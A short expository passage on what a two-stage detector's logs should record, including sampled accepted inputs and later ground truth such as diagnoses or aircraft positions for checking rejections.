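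For a two-stage detector, each log entry should include the input, both scores if both stages ran, the thresholds, the software version and what happened next. The log must also include a sample of accepted inputs, because a log of rejections omits inputs the detector wrongly accepted. If the patient was later diagnosed or the aircraft's position is known from another source, the operator can use that information to check whether a rejection was right.
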